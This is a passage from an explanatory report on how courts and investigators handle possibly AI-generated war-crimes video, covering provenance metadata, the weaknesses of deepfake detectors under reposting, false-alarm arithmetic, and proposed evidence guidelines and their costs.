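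Good records are also unlikely to replace testimony from the person who filmed the footage. Rewald and colleagues note that international judges prefer to hear from an item's author in court. According to *Digital Eyewitnesses*, American courts still prioritize witness testimony, even when a machine produced the evidence.

C2PA evidence has featured in at least one mock hearing, held for British barristers in July 2025. Basile Simon of the Starling Lab, a Stanford group that works on digital evidence, played an expert witness in the fictional case, which concerned an air strike in Yemen. One video had two manifests, one from the Sony camera that filmed it and one from a group of investigative journalists who said they had verified it.

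The barristers spent much of their limited time for metadata on how someone could remove C2PA data and how hard it was to get a certificate. These were reasonable questions, but a better one was whether the journalists were right about the video, since their signature could prove only that they had vouched for it. The expert report did not check their certificate in detail, and Simon thought it should have.

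### How detectors work

A deepfake detector scores a video and labels it fake if the score passes a threshold. Most detectors are trained on large collections of real and generated videos.

Some detectors look for faint noise that generators leave in a picture. Others pass each frame through a general image-recognition model and look for features that tend to separate real pictures from generated ones. Still others compare frames, because generated objects may move or change in slightly unnatural ways. Many newer detectors use models that can also describe a scene, and some explain their results in words.

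A detector's fluent explanation may not be the real reason for its answer. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested Skyra, a detector that explains its answers and receives a time label with each frame. When they replaced the time labels with frame numbers, Skyra's average accuracy across real and fake videos fell to about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Skyra had apparently been relying partly on the labels.

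Detectors are also less reliable on output from generators that were not in their training data. *MNW benchmark* (2025), a test collection from Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS, notes that different generators leave different traces. A detector trained on one generator's traces may miss another's.

### Tests on reposted war footage

For *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,000 real and AI-manipulated videos, including footage of wars, disasters and crimes. They put each video through one to 20 rounds of simulated social media compression. When they set each of 18 detectors to flag only 1% of the real videos as fake, none caught more than 15% of the fakes.

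WaveRep, which looks for traces in the noise, did best at that setting. The researchers measured how often it gave a random fake a higher score than a random real video. This fell from 93% before compression to close to 50%, no better than chance, after five rounds, because compression had removed the noise that WaveRep needed. D3, a detector that compares frames, was never very good, but it stayed at about 69% throughout, so reposting hardly affected it.

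D3's false alarm rate was also 39 percentage points higher on real videos with ordinary camera faults, such as autofocus that keeps shifting or graininess in low light. A video of a night air raid filmed on a cheap phone will probably have both. Two of the detectors that use language models missed more fakes when the videos showed wars, disasters or crimes.

Liang and colleagues tested detectors on videos generated from a real picture, the method Farid suspected in the Evin case. They took 1,830 real clips of crises and other risky events and had nine generators animate the first frame of each. For one generator, they also varied how much real material it received. Detectors trained for the task caught an average of 70.5% of videos made from text alone, 42.7% of those made from a real first frame, and 28.3% of those made from real first and last frames.

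They then imitated what happens to videos online by re-encoding them, halving their width and height, lowering the frame rate, and adding a made-up news logo. Across all nine generators, the share of fakes that these detectors caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. Just adding the logo to re-encoded clips cut the share from 29.9% to 14.0%, although the scene was the same. The network that spread the Evin video had put it in a fake BBC bulletin, which might have fooled some detectors as well as people.

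People were not a reliable backup. Reviewers in the same study mistook real videos for AI-generated ones 22.8% of the time. In a small test by Liu and colleagues, 13 AI specialists did no better than undergraduates.

Both studies generated their own fakes and simulated reposting, and neither tested the main commercial detectors. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial tools in September 2025 on real and fake political material that had circulated online. The tools could do well on still images; Reality Defender, for example, classified 93.5% of them correctly.

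Videos were harder to classify. The most accurate of three commercial tools got 77.3% right, but about 82% of the videos were fake, so calling every video fake would have scored higher. Hive Moderation labelled 66% of the fake videos as real. (One sentence in the paper describes this figure as the share of real videos called fake, but a model that called everything fake scored zero on the same measure, so the measure must count missed fakes.) Lin and colleagues also note that several companies claim more than 98% or 99% accuracy, while four of the tools they tested scored below 65%. The generators have improved since then, and the tools may have too.

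WITNESS runs a service that passes suspicious media from around the world to forensic specialists, who use detectors to analyze it. According to WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, 36% of the cases gave no reliable result, partly because of poor recordings and unsuitable training data.

Language is another likely problem. Tech Policy Press' *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* describes tools designed for English and fast internet connections, and draws on cases from countries including Sudan and Ukraine. None of the three tests above measured how well detectors handle speech in Arabic or Ukrainian, so an office checking a Sudanese voice recording has little basis for trusting a detector's advertised accuracy rate.

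### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better detector can raise mostly false alarms if few of an office's videos are fake. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 videos are fake. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real videos will flag 90 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real videos. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged videos will be fake.

The same detector does much better when fakes are common:

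| Share of the 10,000 videos that are synthetic | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

A detector that catches 90% of fakes may still be wrong about most of the videos it flags. A lawyer who assumes that 90% of flagged videos are fake could call one almost certainly fake when it is probably real.

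Nobody knows what share of war-crimes evidence is synthetic. The Starling Lab reports that 98% of the more than 900 American federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026 had never encountered a deepfake challenge. This suggests that fakes are rare among exhibits in those courts, though the survey would miss any that nobody detected. Fakes are probably much more common among clips on X in the first hours after a strike, so an investigator should worry more when a detector flags one of those clips than when it flags a video from a known witness.

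WaveRep caught only 14.1% of the fakes in compressed footage at a 1% false alarm rate. Among the same 10,000 videos, it would flag about 14 of the 100 fakes, miss the other 86, and wrongly flag 99 real videos.

Running a second detector on the 585 alarms would probably help less than its accuracy suggests, because the two detectors are unlikely to make independent mistakes. One grainy picture can cause both to make a mistake. If the second detector had the same accuracy and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 81 of the fakes and only about 25 of the real videos, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be right.

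### When a detector is still useful

A detector can help an office decide what to examine first. If the office has time to check only 585 of the 10,000 videos, it will find about 90 fakes by checking the flagged ones and about six by choosing at random. The flagged videos should stay in the file as unverified until someone has checked them.

A detector is also more useful when the investigator can get the original file. Reposting removed the traces that WaveRep relied on, so a result for the file on the man's phone deserves more attention than one for a copy that has passed through five messaging groups. A tool that marks the suspicious part of a picture, such as a doorframe that changes shape, is more useful than one that only reports "87% fake", because the investigator can check the marked part herself.

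An office can measure a detector's false alarm rate on the kind of footage it handles. It could take 200 genuine clips from people it knows, post them privately to the relevant platform, download the copies and run the detector on them. If the detector flags 20, its false alarm rate on such footage is around 10%, regardless of the rate the company advertises. Liu and colleagues recommend adjusting a detector's threshold on separate test videos before using it. Lin and colleagues doubt that ordinary users can do this, because those users rarely know which of their videos are real, but groups that work directly with witnesses often do.

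A low detector score is not enough to establish that a clip is authentic, because the detectors in these tests missed too many fakes and a forger can try several versions until one passes.

### The eight pillars

Fénix Foundation, a non-profit that works on technology for international justice, and the Starling Lab have proposed eight "pillars" for handling AI-affected evidence. Rewald and colleagues explained four of them in December 2025. These four adapt the older principles of auditability, corroboration, provenance and prejudice. Prejudice concerns the unfair influence a vivid fake can have on judges.

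Auditability means keeping a record of how investigators collected, processed and stored an item, and who had access to it. AI makes this difficult because even a tool's developers may be unable to explain a particular answer. Rewald and colleagues therefore suggest an "explainable-enough" standard, under which investigators would record which tools they used and make the method as reproducible as they reasonably can. The standard could depend on the type of evidence and change as AI becomes easier to explain.

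If a detector flags the hospital clip, the record might include the tool's name and version, the date, the score, the threshold, and which copy of the clip the analyst tested, so that a colleague could repeat the test. A repeatable result can still be wrong, because a detector can wrongly flag the same grainy clip every time. The record should therefore also include the detector's false alarm rate on similar footage.

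The proposed "chain of generation", a record of how AI made or altered an item, has a similar limit. It would work well for an analyst who sharpens a picture and notes the software and settings. But an anonymous forger will not hand over his prompts, and many companies keep their training data secret. Investigators can use the record to document their own work honestly, but it is unlikely to expose many deepfakes.

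The four pillars specific to AI are explainability, literacy, collaboration and independence. Rewald and colleagues promised to explain them in the following months, but as of early December 2026 no fuller explanation seems to have appeared. "Independence" could mean that an expert should have no ties to the company that sells the detector, or that two tools should not share training data. A court cannot really apply this pillar until someone specifies which meaning is intended.

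### The Leiden Guidelines and the Eurojust-ICC guidelines

The Leiden Guidelines of 2022 describe how international courts have treated digital evidence. Emma Irving helped write both the guidelines and the pillars. A defence lawyer can use the guidelines to find out how judges treated an earlier video whose maker was unknown. The pillars are more like advice for problems that judges have not yet ruled on, so they carry less authority but deal more directly with AI.

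The Eurojust-ICC guidelines, also from 2022, are mostly about how civil society groups can collect information without harming people or spoiling a later investigation. Eurojust, the European Union agency that helps national prosecutors work together, produced them with the ICC Prosecutor's Office. They encourage groups to leave detailed interviews to official investigators where possible, to keep items in their original state, and to record who handled them.

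Both sets of guidelines came out before realistic video generators were widely available, but their advice about originals and careful records is still good. For the hospital strike, a local group would probably do best to start with the Eurojust-ICC guidelines and borrow the audit trail from the pillars if it uses AI tools. The prosecutor's lawyers will need the Leiden Guidelines later.

### What each measure costs

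There seem to be no published figures for what these measures cost small organisations or defence teams. The main costs are fairly clear, though.

| Measure | Small organisation | Defence team |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and a custody log | Free software and a few minutes per file | Little, if the prosecution supplies the files and hashes |
| Capture app | Free, but users need an Android phone for eyeWitness and some training | An expert who can test how the app records time and place |
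| C2PA | A compatible phone or camera, which may cost $9,000 | Someone who can check signatures and certificates |
| Detector | Often a subscription, plus time spent on false alarms | The same, plus access to the best available copy |
| Audit trail for AI tools | A few minutes per item and storage for every output | Time to read the records and repeat important steps |

At two minutes per file, one person could hash and log 1,000 videos in less than a week. Checking all 585 alarms from the detector at an hour each would take the same person about 15 weeks, and most of the flagged videos would turn out to be real.

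The ICC prosecutor's duty to disclose doubts about her evidence probably covers a detector's warning about a video she plans to use. If she discloses hundreds of warnings without saying how often the detector is wrong, a defence team of five may spend weeks on false alarms. If she withholds warnings she thinks are false, the defence may never learn about one that was correct.
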